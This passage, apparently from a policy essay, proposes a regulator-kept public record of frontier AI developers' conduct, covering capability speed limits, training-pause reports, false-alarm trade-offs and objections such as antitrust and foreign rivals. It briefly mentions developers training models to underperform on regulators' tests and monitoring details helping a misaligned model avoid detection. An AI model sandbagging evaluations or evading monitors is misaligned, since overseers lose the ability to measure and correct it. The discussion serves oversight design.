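|---|---|
| Whether the developer has filed every report on time | The reports |
| Whether it finished the required review before internal use began | The review and test results |
| Whether it has kept within its speed limit | Scores, computing power and model versions |
| Whether it has paused a training run, and the dates | What it was training |

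The speed limit would need a clear definition. The regulator could set a maximum improvement per quarter on a confidential set of tests, measured from the start of the quarter so that small updates count together. It could let a developer far behind the others move faster, since catching up is compatible with restraint. The public would see only whether each company had kept to its own limit, so the record would not show which companies were close to each other.

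Suppose the limit is 10 points, and on April 1 a developer starts internally using a model that scores 18 points higher than its best model at the start of the quarter. It reports the model by April 7. The regulator repeats the tests and announces by April 21 that the developer has exceeded its limit. Rivals learn this within 20 days of the model's first use, instead of after 183 days, but they don't learn its score.

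A mistaken announcement could start a race, so the regulator might want a second team to confirm the result. Suppose one set of tests catches racing 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. In the repeated game with noisy reports, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.59. Requiring two independent sets of tests to both show a violation lowers the detection rate to 64 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.25 percent, and raises the required δ only slightly, to 0.61.

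In return, the first false alarm comes after 400 periods on average instead of 20. At a δ of 0.9, restraint is then worth 1.98 per period instead of 1.69. The second test is therefore worthwhile if the developers are patient enough and the tests don't share flaws. If the second test took another two weeks, rivals would hear of the violation on May 5, after 34 days.

Reports of pauses would also help. Under this design, competitors could have learned of Anthropic's April training freeze within about three weeks, while it was still going on, instead of at the end of August.

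The record would be reliable only if the regulator knew about every model. A developer that hid a model completely would have a clean record, and rivals might trust that record more than the company's own word. A developer could also train its models to do badly on the regulator's tests. Inspectors would need access to computing records and staff, as well as the models the company chose to show them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, who might be able to do some of this work.

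### Objections

The public record would give attackers little help because it contains no technical details. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without creating a security risk, but details of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. The greater danger is that someone steals the regulator's confidential files. The regulator could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive evidence at the company's offices and taking away only its conclusions.

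Trade secrets are harder to protect if the rule is to remain useful to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some information to regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. The delay protects a product launch, but it also gives a hidden lead more time to grow. A conduct record reveals much less than a system card, but when a notice shows that a company has exceeded its limit, competitors still learn that a stronger product may be coming. Any rule that alerts rivals to racing has this drawback. Some companies already publish more revealing figures voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

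Antitrust law is another concern. The US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a court could treat a private exchange of development plans as evidence of such an agreement. The legal risk is lower if the law requires the disclosure, a regulator publishes it, and each company decides on its own how to respond. But disclosure can harm customers even without an agreement, as it harmed Danish builders when the government published concrete prices. The record should therefore leave out prices, customers and release plans. Even so, developers might slow down useful products along with dangerous ones.

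Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much money or staff time reporting would take, but they expect most of the administrative work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and safety cases. A deadline of four business days would still be demanding if models changed every week, so the first notice could contain just the date and a few yes-or-no answers, leaving the analysis for the quarterly report.

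Publicity could also make companies less willing to look for problems. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect those that corrected their own mistakes in good faith. But a regulator can't protect a developer from its rivals' response, which is the main penalty in a trigger strategy. Developers would still have a reason not to test too thoroughly, so the regulator would have to set minimum standards for the tests or run them itself.

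Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. If a Chinese developer were outside the rules, American companies could watch each other slow down and still feel they had to race against it. That developer could also learn from the public record when they had slowed. The EU's rules can cover foreign companies that sell models in Europe, but not those that operate only in their home countries.

A regulator could loosen the speed limits if it had good evidence that an outside rival was catching up. Companies several months ahead could also pause briefly without losing their lead, though they probably couldn't slow down permanently. The record might help persuade a foreign government that American companies had really slowed down, which Lifland hopes a pause would do. But that government would have to trust an American regulator, which would have an obvious reason to understate how fast American companies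 were moving.
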